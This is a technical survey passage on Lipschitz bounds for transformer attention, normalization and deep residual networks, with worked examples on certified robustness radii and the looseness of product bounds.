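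A finite Lipschitz constant for standard attention is credible only if it comes with a limit on the size of the tokens, either in the assumptions or in the formula. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a constant of 1 for the step that combines queries, keys and values, provided that these have unit norm in the norm the paper uses. The paper notes that the constant does not hold for other inputs. The bound in *SpecFormer* (2024), which applies near a single input, multiplies the weight norms by the square of the input's size.

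### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns the worst inputs, which are rare. In the three-token example with t = 100, the derivative is above 1 only when the first token is within about 0.09 of zero. When the first token is at 0.1, the derivative is about 0.46, because the softmax gives almost all the weight to the token at 100 and a small change in the scores barely changes the weights.

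*How Smooth Is Attention?* proves a general version of this. In almost every arrangement of tokens, each token has a single highest score, so scaling up the arrangement makes each token give nearly all its weight to one token. The variance then vanishes exponentially fast, and the limit of the local Lipschitz constant is at most √n · ‖V‖, the bound for a fixed attention map. The exceptions, such as arrangements with a token at exactly zero, have zero total volume. According to the paper, this limit oversimplifies real attention, in which tokens usually spread their weight over several others.

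The rarity of steep inputs offers little reassurance in certification, because an adversary can search for them. The steep region also has nonzero width at any finite scale, like the interval around zero in the example.

A more important limitation is that the proof relies on tokens of unlimited size, which attention layers in real networks don't receive. Pixel values have a fixed range, and a language model has a finite vocabulary. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats bounded inputs as no significant restriction in practice. Most transformers also normalize tokens before they reach an attention layer, commonly with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a trained scale and shift. The normalized token's length can't exceed a limit set by the trained scale and shift, however large the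 token was before.

When token lengths are limited, standard attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant, because its Jacobian is continuous and a continuous function has a maximum on a closed, bounded set. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) claims a finite constant only for a fixed number of tokens in such a set, and cites Kim and colleagues to explain the restriction. Kim and colleagues point out that proving the constant is finite doesn't show how large it is. In the three-token example, the derivative can still reach 6,667 when token lengths are at most 100.

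## How sensitive is attention when its inputs are bounded?

When every token vector has norm at most R, attention's Lipschitz constant depends on R, the weights and the number of tokens n. The normalization step that usually sets R also magnifies some changes to its input, so a bound on attention alone doesn't bound the two steps together.

### Normalization has a gain of its own

LayerNorm turns a token x into

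γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β.

The mean and variance are taken over the token's own d entries, γ and β are the trained scale and shift, and ε is a small constant, as in batch normalization. Before the scale and shift, the entries have mean 0 and variance at most 1, so the token's length is at most √d. The scale multiplies this length by at most the largest entry of γ in absolute value, and the shift adds at most the length of β. BERT and the GPT-2 model discussed below have d = 768, so with unit scale and no shift, R is √768, or about 27.7.

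RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, divides a token by the root mean square of its entries and then applies the scale. It does not subtract the mean or add a shift. The original transformer normalizes after each residual connection (a link that adds a block's input to its output), while most newer transformers normalize just before attention. In both designs, attention receives normalized tokens.

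Normalization brings tokens of very different sizes to about the same length, so it enlarges small tokens and any changes to them. If a token's entries have standard deviation s, LayerNorm with unit scale magnifies a small change by up to 1/√(s² + ε). With ε = 0.00001, this factor is 1 at s = 1, about 95 at s = 0.01, and 316 at s = 0, where all the entries are equal. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives the general limit as the largest entry of the scale vector γ divided by √ε. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* points out that this limit is finite only because ε is positive.

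The simplest valid bound for LayerNorm followed by attention is therefore 316 times the attention bound, even if the tokens in a trained network never come close to s = 0. For RMSNorm, Castin, Ablin and Peyré suggest in *How Smooth Is Attention?* absorbing the scale into Q, K and V and applying their attention bound with R = 1. This covers only the attention step. Dividing a token by its length can magnify changes by a factor of 1 over that length, which has no upper limit without an ε.

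### A bound that grows with the square root of n

For a single attention head whose n tokens all have length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^(1/2).

The proof starts from the three sums in the Jacobian. Let the tokens change by ε₁, …, εₙ, with a total Euclidean length of 1. The proof brings in V only at the end.

1. The first sum averages the token changes. For each output, the average has length at most 1, so the squared lengths add up to at most n over the n outputs.
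2. The second sum comes from the change in token i's query and equals Cᵢ A εᵢ. Because the tokens lie within a ball of radius R, the norm of the covariance Cᵢ is at most R². The squares add up to at most ‖A‖² R⁴.
3. The third sum comes from the changes in the keys. Its length is at most ‖A‖ R² for each output, so the squares add up to at most n ‖A‖² R⁴.
4. The square of a sum of three numbers is at most three times the sum of their squares. Adding the totals, multiplying by 3 and by ‖V‖², and taking the square root gives the bound.

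These steps, from the paper's appendix, give n + 1 where the theorem has 4n + 1. The larger number comes from bounding a token's distance from the weighted average in step 3 by 2R, which is correct but looser than necessary. The published bound is valid, but for large R it is about twice as large as the proof requires.

Castin and colleagues also construct inputs that produce growth like √n. Suppose that V is the identity and that A has a negative eigenvalue −λ with a unit eigenvector u. Put one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at −Ru. Each of the n − 1 tokens then has its highest score with the single token and gives it most of its attention, provided that R is large enough. When the single token moves, n − 1 outputs move with it. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

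√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−2λR²)).

A similar arrangement works for a positive eigenvalue, with λ equal to one eighth of that eigenvalue. The lower bound is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n is at most 1 + e^(2λR²). Castin and colleagues find that λR² is around 100 to 1,000 for real text in BERT and GPT-2, so the condition on n holds for any text a computer could process.

The two bounds grow at the same rate with n, but their values can be far apart. For one-dimensional tokens with V = 1, A = −1, n = 100 and R = 2, the lower bound is 9.6 and the published upper bound is 140. At R = 1, the lower bound is 0.69, which is not useful because some inputs are known to have a local constant of 1.

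### A bound that does not depend on n

The √n bound goes to infinity as the sequence gets longer. The mean-field approach avoids this by treating the input as a distribution of tokens instead of a list. It measures the difference between two inputs by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the tokens must move to turn one distribution into the other. Using calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, Castin and colleagues obtain the bound

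‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²),

which also holds for every finite number of tokens. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1 and n = 100, the values are:

| Bound | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| √n bound, as published (4n + 1) | 38.8 | 140 |
| √n bound, as the proof gives it (n + 1) | 24.6 | 71.7 |
| Mean-field bound | 29.6 | about 38,750 |

At R = 1, the mean-field bound is lower than the published √n bound for sequences of more than 58 tokens. At R = 2, it is lower only for sequences of more than about 7.7 million tokens. At R = 27.7, the mean-field bound has 671 digits, while the published √n bound for 100 tokens is about 26,600.

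Castin and colleagues construct inputs whose local Lipschitz constant also grows exponentially in R², though with a smaller exponent, so the exponential in the bound isn't just a weakness of the proof. These inputs place one token at one point and all the others at a second point, and they need about e^(2λR²) tokens. Sequences in practice are much shorter, so the √n bound is the relevant one.

All these figures are for the worst input within the radius. If all the tokens are identical and V is the identity, the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 for every n and R, because the Jacobian then only averages the changes to the tokens. Castin and colleagues also state a version of the bound that uses the largest distance between two tokens instead of R. For 100 identical tokens this distance is zero, but the bound is still 17.3, because step 1 of the proof allows for the case where every output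 depends on the same single token, regardless of the actual attention map.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured how the local constant grows with n in attention layers of BERT and GPT-2. They tested BERT with and without a causal mask, and GPT-2 with trained and with random weights. The text came from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG_NEWS, a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten non-overlapping passages, ran them through the model, and recorded the inputs to a chosen attention layer.

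For 100 tokens of 768 numbers each, the layer's Jacobian is a 76,800 by 76,800 matrix with about 5.9 billion entries. Castin and colleagues used power iteration to find its spectral norm without computing the whole matrix. They measured the attention layer without the normalization before it.

On real text, the local constant grew roughly in proportion to n^(1/4) for both forms of BERT and for GPT-2 with random weights. Going from 25 to 100 tokens therefore multiplied it by about 1.4, whereas the worst-case rate would double it.

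In trained GPT-2, however, the local constant could grow even faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a fixed R, and GPT-2's average token norm after LayerNorm changes with the length of the passage. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the vectors that GPT-2 adds to its tokens to mark their positions. The n^(1/4) rate is an observation about particular models and passages of up to 100 tokens, so extrapolating it to the much longer inputs of current language models would be risky.

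To test the worst case, Castin and colleagues first tried gradient ascent on the local constant, which worked poorly. They then built inputs by hand from the weights of one head:

- If the largest real eigenvalue of A is at least eight times as large as the negative of the smallest, take a unit eigenvector u of the largest. Put one token at Ru and all the others at Ru/2.
- Otherwise, take a unit eigenvector u of the smallest eigenvalue. Put one token at Ru and all the others at −Ru.

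On these inputs, the local constant grew like √n. For the two BERT models, R was 15.5 and 21.5, close to the average token norm on real text. For GPT-2 with random weights, Castin and colleagues had to set R to 100 because smaller values gave slower growth. The average norm of its real tokens is 27.7.

The constructed inputs are arrangements of vectors that may not correspond to any text. LayerNorm with unit scale and no shift couldn't produce the first kind, since it gives nearly every token vector the same length. The experiment confirms that √n is the right rate for tokens anywhere in a ball of radius R, but it doesn't show whether an adversary who can change only the words or pixels could reach that rate.

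### A local bound from the attention map

The bounds so far use only the weights, n and R. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, also use the attention map P at the input in question. Let X be the matrix with the tokens as its rows. Their bound on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at X is

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖),

where Pᵢ is row i of the attention map and M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of the softmax when its output is p. The first term covers the averaging of the token changes, and the second covers the changes in queries and keys.

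The norm of M(p) shows how strongly the attention weights react to a change in the scores. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two largest weights in a row. Yudin and colleagues prove that the norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), which is never more than 1/2. Three cases show how the formula behaves:

| Attention weights in the row | p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.135 |
| 100 equal weights of 0.01 | 0.01 |

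In all three cases the formula gives the exact norm. Yudin and colleagues also compared the formula's value with the exact norm for selected heads of a large vision transformer, a network that applies attention to image patches, and found ratios only slightly above 1.

The softmax is most sensitive when two tokens share all the attention equally. It is insensitive when one token has nearly all the attention and, measured in Euclidean length, when many tokens have equal weights, since each of those weights can change only a little. Yudin and colleagues used this finding to design a training penalty called JaSMin, which pushes attention rows away from the sensitive distributions between these two extremes.

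However, a small softmax Jacobian doesn't by itself make attention insensitive, because the bound also contains ‖X‖². If 100 tokens of length R all point the same way, ‖X‖² is 100R², which cancels the 0.01 from the equal weights. The following table applies the bound to one-dimensional tokens with Q = K = V = 1:

| Tokens | Local constant | Bound from the attention map | Published √n bound |
|---|---|---|---|
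| 100 tokens at 1 | 1 | 3 | 38.8 |
| 100 tokens at 2 | 1 | 9 | 140 |
| 0, 10 and −10 | 67 | 134 | 625 |
| 2 tokens at 2, 98 tokens at −2 | 1.4 | 395 | 140 |

The attention map makes the bound much tighter in the first three rows but looser in the last. In that row, the two tokens at 2 divide their attention almost equally between themselves, so the softmax term is close to its maximum of 0.5. But moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output, because the two tokens are identical. The bound doesn't account for this because it multiplies the size of the tokens by the sensitivity of the weights, whether or not the affected tokens differ.

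In the worst case, the bound grows in proportion to n instead of √n, so Yudin and colleagues derive a second version, ‖V‖(√n + 2√n ‖A‖R²), which does not use the attention map. With unit norms and n = 100, it gives 30 at R = 1 and 90 at R = 2. They present this as a constant-factor improvement on the bound from Castin and colleagues. These values are smaller than the 38.8 and 140 given by Castin and colleagues' published theorem, but larger than the 24.6 and 71.7 that the theorem's proof supports.

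Yudin and colleagues also compared bounds on ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each attention head, they plotted their bound, the √n bound and the *SpecFormer* bound alongside the exact norm of the Jacobian, on a logarithmic scale. They averaged the bounds over the whole validation set and the exact values over 100 images. They conclude that their bound is the tightest in practice.

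The *SpecFormer* bound is a weak baseline because it scales with n(n + 1) times the squared size of the input. For 100 identical tokens of length 1, it gives about 2 million, while the exact value is 1. The comparison also favours the new bound because Yudin and colleagues had trained this ViT-B with JaSMin, which directly reduces the softmax term. The plots therefore don't show how much tighter the new bound is for an ordinary vision transformer.

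### The role of the norm

Emadi objects to the factor √n altogether. Transformers process short and long sequences without becoming unstable, he argues, so a bound that grows with the length must be measuring the wrong thing. He replaces the Euclidean length of the whole input change with the largest change in any single token. An attention layer averages values, and an average can't change by more than the largest change among the values, so the number of tokens drops out. For one head, his bound amounts to

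‖V‖ (1 + 2θ‖A‖R²),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the attention weights. With unit norms and θ = 1, it equals 3 at R = 1 and 9 at R = 2, for any n.

When a row's tokens are split into two groups whose total attention weights are as equal as possible, θ is four times the product of those totals. Two tokens with weights of 0.5 give θ = 1, the maximum. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.36. A hundred equal weights also give 1, although the Euclidean norm of the softmax Jacobian is then only 0.01.

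The two results measure the same change in different norms. If 50 of the 100 scores rise by a tiny amount δ and the other 50 fall by δ, each weight changes by 0.01δ, so the absolute changes add up to δ. Emadi divides this total by the largest score change, δ, and gets 1. In Euclidean length, the weights change by 0.1δ and the scores by 10δ, so the ratio is 0.01. Despite this small ratio, an adversary who can move every score a little can still redirect a good deal of evenly spread attention.

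Emadi also measured θ during training in models with 774 million parameters. It stayed close to 1 throughout, so attention in these models did not become less sensitive in this norm by concentrating on a few tokens.

Converting Emadi's bound to Euclidean distance brings back the factor √n. If each of 100 output tokens moves by at most 3, together they can move by a Euclidean distance of up to 30. The second version of Yudin and colleagues' bound also gives 30 at R = 1, and the two formulas agree for every n and R when θ is 1. Emadi's bound is therefore no tighter in Euclidean distance. It is more useful when the later layers use only one output token, as in some image classifiers, because the bound on that token's change has no factor √n.

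### Masks, several heads and other variants

The same proof applies with a causal mask, except that the sums for token i cover only the first i tokens. For this case, Castin and colleagues publish a bound with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which gives 24.6 instead of 38.8 at R = 1 and n = 100. The proof for unmasked attention also gives 24.6, so the difference doesn't mean that the mask makes attention more robust. The growth with n remains under a mask, because all later tokens can attend to the first one.

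Adding constant vectors to the queries and keys, as BERT does, has little effect on the analysis. The vector added to the keys shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The bound does have to allow for the vector added to the queries, because it can make them longer.

For multi-head attention, Castin and colleagues use a bound from Kim and colleagues that multiplies each head's Lipschitz constant by the norm of the part of the output matrix that acts on that head, then sums the results. With 12 heads, each with constant L and a norm of 1, the bound is 12L. But the heads' outputs are concatenated before the output matrix mixes them, so the squared norms of their changes add. An intermediate step in the proof by Yudin and colleagues uses this fact, which gives a bound of √12 · L, or about 3.5L, if the whole output matrix has norm 1. Neither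 bound accounts for whether the heads are most sensitive to the same change in the input, a question Castin and colleagues leave to future work.

More recent papers extend these results to related layers. *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* (2025) finds that when attention scores depend on more than two tokens, the bound grows with n at the same rate regardless of how many tokens enter each score. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* proves that cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, has a finite Lipschitz constant, again for a fixed number of bounded tokens. In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues still list the √n bound among the main results for standard attention.

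### Bounding the change from one fixed input

The bound from the attention map holds at a single point, because the map changes as the input moves. Certifying a prediction requires a bound that holds for every perturbation up to some size. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far the output can move from its value at a given input X when X is perturbed by at most r.

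This is weaker than a local Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can differ between any two points in the ball around X. It is still enough for a certificate, which only requires comparing perturbed inputs with the original. If the output can move by at most D, the prediction cannot change when the margin exceeds √2 · D.

Havens and colleagues split the output change into two parts. The first is the effect of the token changes under the old attention map. It is linear, so they can compute its maximum exactly as the spectral norm of one large matrix. This matrix combines all the heads and the residual connection, so it reflects whether they reinforce or offset one another. The second part is the effect of the change in the attention map on the new tokens. They bound it by multiplying a bound on the change in the scores by the softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1 and the size of the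 perturbed values.

For one head and 100 tokens all equal to 1, again with Q = K = V = 1, the first part is exactly r. For small r, the bound on the second part is about 200r, although the true effect is negligible. Using 1/2 as the softmax constant would halve this bound without further assumptions. Using the constant at this input, 0.01, would reduce the bound to about 2r, but this requires first proving that the attention stays nearly uniform throughout the ball.

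In the vision transformers that Havens and colleagues tested, the first part was larger, so computing it exactly made a real difference. The second part depends on token size and on the query, key and value weights. Havens and colleagues see this as a theoretical reason for placing a normalization layer before attention. Normalization clearly helps the attention step, but a certificate for the whole network must also include the normalization layer's gain, which is largest for the tokens it enlarges most.

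## How do the number of layers and the size of the weights set the bound for a whole network?

A few rules combine bounds on individual layers into a bound on the whole network. For a chain of layers, they give the product bound, which multiplies the layers' bounds together. It takes little computation for a network of any size, but Brau and colleagues call it overly pessimistic. In a deep network, modest layer bounds can multiply to a huge number.

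### The rules of combination

Suppose that two functions f and g have Lipschitz bounds L_f and L_g. If g takes the output of f as its input, the bounds multiply:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖.

If f and g take the same input and the network adds their outputs, their Lipschitz bounds add. The sum changes by no more than the change in f plus the change in g, which is at most (L_f + L_g) ‖x − y‖.

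A residual block computes x + f(x). The identity has a constant of 1, so the addition rule bounds the block's constant by 1 + L_f. The true constant may be lower. If f(x) = −x/2, for example, it is 1/2, but the rule gives 1.5. The rule is exact when f is the identity. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the block then doubles its input, so a stack of such blocks doubles it at every layer.

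The bounds of parallel attention heads also add, each multiplied by the norm of its part of the output matrix, because that matrix sums the heads' contributions. If a network only concatenates two outputs, the squares of their changes add, so the Euclidean bound is √(L_f² + L_g²), which is never larger than L_f + L_g.

These rules cover most architectures. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) also gives a bound for any network whose connections form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that signals can branch and merge but never loop back.

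### Weight norms as the base, layer count as the exponent

For a chain of N dense or convolutional layers with ReLU between them, the composition rule gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of each layer's full matrix. If every layer has norm w, the bound is w^N. Doubling every norm multiplies it by 2^N.

| Norm of each layer | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
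| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With residual connections, the factor for each block is 1 + L instead of L. Doubling L then less than doubles the factor, but shrinking the weights cannot bring the bound below 1.

A block usually contains several weight matrices, so its bound can change faster than any single norm. Doubling both matrices of a two-layer dense sub-block quadruples its bound. In an attention layer, the norms of the value and output matrices multiply the whole bound, while those of the query and key matrices multiply only the term that grows with R², the square of the token radius. Doubling all four matrices makes the bound up to 16 times as large, even if the tokens stay the same size.

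The bound for the whole network can be much smaller if the calculation uses each layer's own bound instead of the largest one throughout. Suppose that eleven residual blocks have a bound of 2 and a twelfth has a bound of 8. After adding 1 to each for the skip connection, the product is 3¹¹ × 9, or about 1.6 million. Using 8 for every block gives 9¹², or about 280 billion. Newhouse and colleagues use the individual norms to tighten an earlier theorem for LipsFormer, a transformer design from 2023.

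### Why attention requires two passes

The bound for a dense layer depends only on its weights, so the order of calculation doesn't matter. The bound for an attention layer also depends on the radius of the tokens that reach it, and every earlier layer can change that radius. Newhouse and colleagues therefore go through the network twice:

1. Start from a limit on the length of the first tokens and work out how much each block can lengthen them. For a dense sub-block, the factor is at most the product of its two weight norms. For attention it is the product of the norms of the value and output matrices, because an average of values is no longer than the longest value. Combine the result with the residual connection to get the radius for the next block.
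2. Use these radii to bound each attention layer, then combine the bounds of all the layers.

If the layers have constant terms, the first pass needs more than the norms, because a constant vector can make a token vector longer even though it doesn't affect the layer's Lipschitz constant.

The radius R can greatly affect the bound. For example, suppose a network has four attention layers with ordinary residual connections and no normalization, and V and A have norm 1. If a change is measured by the largest change in any token, each attention layer has a bound of 1 + 2R². The layer's output can be as long as its longest input token, so adding that output to the input can double the radius each time.

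| Layer | Token radius R | Attention bound | Factor with residual | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 33 | 34 | 1,360 |
| 4 | 8 | 129 | 130 | 176,800 |

If the radius had stayed at 1, the product would be 4⁴, or 256. With N layers, the growing radius gives about 2.7 × 2^(N²) instead of 4^N, so the exponent grows with the square of the number of layers. For twelve layers, the product is about 6 × 10⁴³ with the growing radius and 17 million with the radius fixed at 1.

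Normalization just before each attention layer resets the radius, which makes the first pass trivial, but the second pass must include the normalization's gain.

Newhouse and colleagues make a small error in their second pass. They divide GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope, so that its Lipschitz constant is 1. They then divide the bound on the dense sub-block by 1.1289 again, although the correct bound is the product of its two weight norms. In their most tightly constrained design, which has 24 residual connections and weight norms of 1, this makes the bound only about 6% too low.

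### A worked network

One example is an image classifier that starts with a convolutional stem and ends with a linear classification layer, each with a bound of 2. Between them are twelve transformer blocks. Each block has an attention sub-block with a bound of 3 and a dense sub-block with a bound of 4, and both sub-blocks have a residual connection. All the bounds are Euclidean. The figures of 3 and 4 include the normalization in each sub-block, which is optimistic because the gain of LayerNorm alone can reach 316 in the worst case.

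One transformer block has a bound of (1 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 20. The whole network has a bound of

2 × 20¹² × 2 = 4 × 20¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

With a margin of 10, the certified radius is then 10 / (1.414 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The smallest change an ordinary image file can store is about nine trillion times as large.

The stem and the classification layer contribute only a factor of 4, and the rest comes from the repeated blocks. A thirteenth block would make the bound 20 times larger. Halving the bounds of all 24 sub-blocks, to 1.5 and 2, reduces the total to about 1.3 × 10¹¹, which is still far too large to be useful. This divides the bound by about 130,000, whereas the same halving in a chain without residual connections would divide it by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

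Now replace each residual sum with the weighted average

(23/24) x + (1/24) block(x),

where 24 is the number of residual connections. A sub-block with bound L then contributes a factor of (23 + L)/24 instead of 1 + L. The attention factor is 26/24 and the dense factor is 27/24, so the whole network has a bound of

4 × (26/24 × 27/24)¹² ≈ 43.

With the same margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 0.16, enough to cover a change of 41 out of 256 levels in one pixel value.

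However, this is a different network, and there is no reason to expect the same margin. The weighted average equals 23/24 × (x + block(x)/23), so each block has only 1/23 of its former influence relative to the direct link, and a trained network changed this way can't be expected to give the same answers. Training a new network with weighted averages helps keep the bound small only if something also keeps the weights small. If the weights grow until each block's output is 23 times larger, the block's output and the direct link return to their old proportions, and most of the benefit is lost.

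### When the bound does not grow with depth

Adding more blocks to the weighted version barely changes its bound. With N transformer blocks and 2N residual connections, each block output gets a weight of 1/(2N). If the sub-blocks keep their bounds of 3 and 4, the network's bound approaches but never exceeds 4e^2.5 (about 48.7) as N grows.

Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, use this idea to design networks whose bound is independent of depth. They want training to behave similarly at different sizes, so that a learning rate tuned on a small network also works on a large one. They give each component a "sensitivity", which is meant to be a Lipschitz bound with respect to its input, and combine these numbers by multiplication and addition. To keep the bound finite at any depth, they require each residual block, including its direct link, to have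 a sensitivity of either 1 or 1 plus an amount proportional to 1/depth. Their example network uses the second option.

To get a sensitivity of exactly 1, they combine weighted averages with restrictions on what goes into the average. They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its dimension. Dense layers must have a norm of at most 1 in this measure. Attention must satisfy three further conditions:

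- The queries, keys and values have an RMS of at most 1.
- The layer divides the dot products by the query dimension d, not by √d as in standard attention.
- The layer multiplies its output by 1/3.

Averaging can't magnify the changes in the values, so the proof mainly has to bound the changes in the attention weights. The absolute changes in each row of weights sum to at most the largest query change plus the largest key change, because dividing by d turns the dot product into an average over coordinates. Dividing by √d instead would make this sum up to √d times larger, or 8 times for heads of dimension 64. The queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, so a token change of 1 can change each of them by 1 and the output by a total of 3, which the factor 1/3 reduces to 1.

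This result guides the design of a network but does not certify a trained model. Large and colleagues' formal proposition on depth concerns second derivatives, while the bound on the first derivative follows from multiplying layer sensitivities that each equal one. For some components, they use a typical sensitivity instead of a worst-case bound. They assign GELU a sensitivity of 1/√2, which suits inputs with balanced signs, and multiply the function by √2 to bring this to one. The scaled function's worst-case constant is about 1.6. In a network with twelve dense sub-blocks and 24 weighted averages, this multiplies the overall bound by only 1.34.

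LayerNorm is a bigger problem. The paper assigns it a sensitivity of 1, which is roughly right when a token's RMS is near 1. But the paper's definition of LayerNorm has no ε, so the gain grows without limit as a token's RMS approaches zero. The limits on the weights are also not enforced during training.

Newhouse and colleagues remove LayerNorm and enforce the limits. If the tokens entering the first layer have an RMS of at most 1 and every weight norm is at most 1, the weighted averages keep the RMS at or below 1 in all later layers, so the conditions for attention hold at every layer. Once the weight norms exceed 1, both passes of the calculation produce larger numbers. In their transformers with 145 million parameters, raising the limit on the weight norms from 1 to 8 raised the bound from 10 to between 10¹⁰⁵ and 10¹³⁴, and a limit of 16 gave a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

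### Width, kernel size, heads and sequence length

Only depth appears directly as an exponent among these quantities, but the effect of enlarging every layer's bound also compounds across layers. The following table shows how the bound of a twelve-layer chain without residual connections changes when one quantity doubles.

| What doubles | Factor for one layer | Factor for twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
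| Every weight norm | 2 | 4,096 |
| Width, random weights of fixed size | 1.41 | 64 |
| Width, random weights rescaled to suit | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel side, channel matrices of fixed norm | up to 4 | up to 17 million |
| Number of heads, adding their bounds | 2 | 4,096 |
| Number of heads, adding squared changes | 1.41 | 64 |
| Sequence length, Euclidean norm | 1.41 | 64 |
| Sequence length, largest token change | 1 | 1 |

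The effect of width therefore depends on the weights. A large square matrix of random weights with standard deviation s has a spectral norm of about 2s√d, where d is the width. Dividing the weights by √d makes the norm roughly independent of width. An orthogonal matrix has a norm of 1 at any width. Large and colleagues use orthogonal matrices to initialize their dense and convolutional layers.

A k × k convolution is a sum of k² operations, each of which shifts the image and applies one channel matrix at every position. Shifting doesn't increase an image's norm, so by the addition rule, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the k² matrices' spectral norms. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), this bound is 4, which is exact under circular padding with four pixels. For (1, 1, −1), the bound is 3, although the true constant is at most √5, about 2.24. If each matrix has norm 1, the bound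 is 9 for a 3 × 3 kernel and 49 for a 7 × 7 kernel. Large and colleagues divide the output by k² to cancel this growth.

They also state that attention has unit sensitivity with any number of heads. The conditions on the queries, keys and values must then hold in each head separately, because a vector with an RMS of 1 across 12 heads can have an RMS of √12, or about 3.5, in one of them. In their proof, they also measure a change by taking the largest token change in each head and averaging over heads. If different tokens change most in different heads, this average can be up to √12 times the largest change in any whole token. The proof therefore doesn't fully establish the claim for multiple heads.

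The choice of norm matters more for a network than for a single layer because the effect of sequence length on each layer's bound compounds across layers. Suppose a network has twelve attention layers acting on 100 tokens, with ordinary residual connections, V and A of norm 1, a radius that stays at 1, and no normalization gain. Each attention layer has a Euclidean bound of 30, as in the previous section, and the residual connection adds 1, so the product is 31¹², or about 8 × 10¹⁷. If the norm is instead the largest change in any token, each attention layer has a bound of 3 and the product is 4¹², or about 17 million.

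The second calculation still gives a valid Euclidean guarantee. No single token can change by more than the Euclidean length of the whole input change, so each output token changes by at most 17 million times that length. Converting this to a bound on the Euclidean length of the change across all 100 output tokens multiplies it by 10 once, whereas the first calculation includes that factor at every layer.

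Other changes of norm change the bound's value without improving the guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues report RMS bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 for two small dense networks trained on CIFAR-10. These networks take in 3,072 numbers and return 10 scores, so the equivalent Euclidean bounds, 0.87 and 435, are smaller by a factor of √(3,072/10), or about 17.5. The hidden layers' widths cancel in the conversion.

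The meaning of a certified radius also depends on the norm. If the image in the worked example has 3,072 values, the Euclidean radius of 0.16 allows all of them to change at once by only about 0.003 each, which is less than one level.

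## Why does multiplying layer bounds overstate a network's sensitivity?

The product bound equals a network's Lipschitz constant only if every layer can stretch the same small input change by its maximum amount. After each layer, the change must point in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and in most networks no input change meets this condition.

### Worst directions rarely line up

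The linear layer diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10 and the second by 0.1. If the next layer is diag(0.1, 10), the two together return every input unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant of the pair is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100.

If both layers were diag(10, 0.1), the bound of 100 would be exact. Between these extremes, the pair's constant depends on the angle between the first layer's most-stretched output and the direction the second layer stretches most. At 60 degrees, the constant is about 50, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and with 768 dimensions the typical cosine is about 0.036.

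*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear networks that, like the pair above, return their input unchanged. In such a network, the layers other than W must jointly undo W, so the product of their norms is at least the norm of W's inverse. The product bound is therefore at least the condition number of W, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, here 10/0.1 = 100. The bound is exact only if every layer has a condition number of 1, meaning it stretches all directions equally.

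### The error compounds with depth

Random matrices show how quickly the gap grows. Take N large square matrices whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance 1/width. Each has a spectral norm of about 2, so the product bound is 2^N. Nait Saada and Naderi (2024), in *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value*, prove that as the width grows, the norm of the product itself approaches

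((N + 1)^(N+1) / N^N)^(1/2).

They don't claim the result as new, only the simple proof.

| Number of matrices | Norm of the product | Product of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

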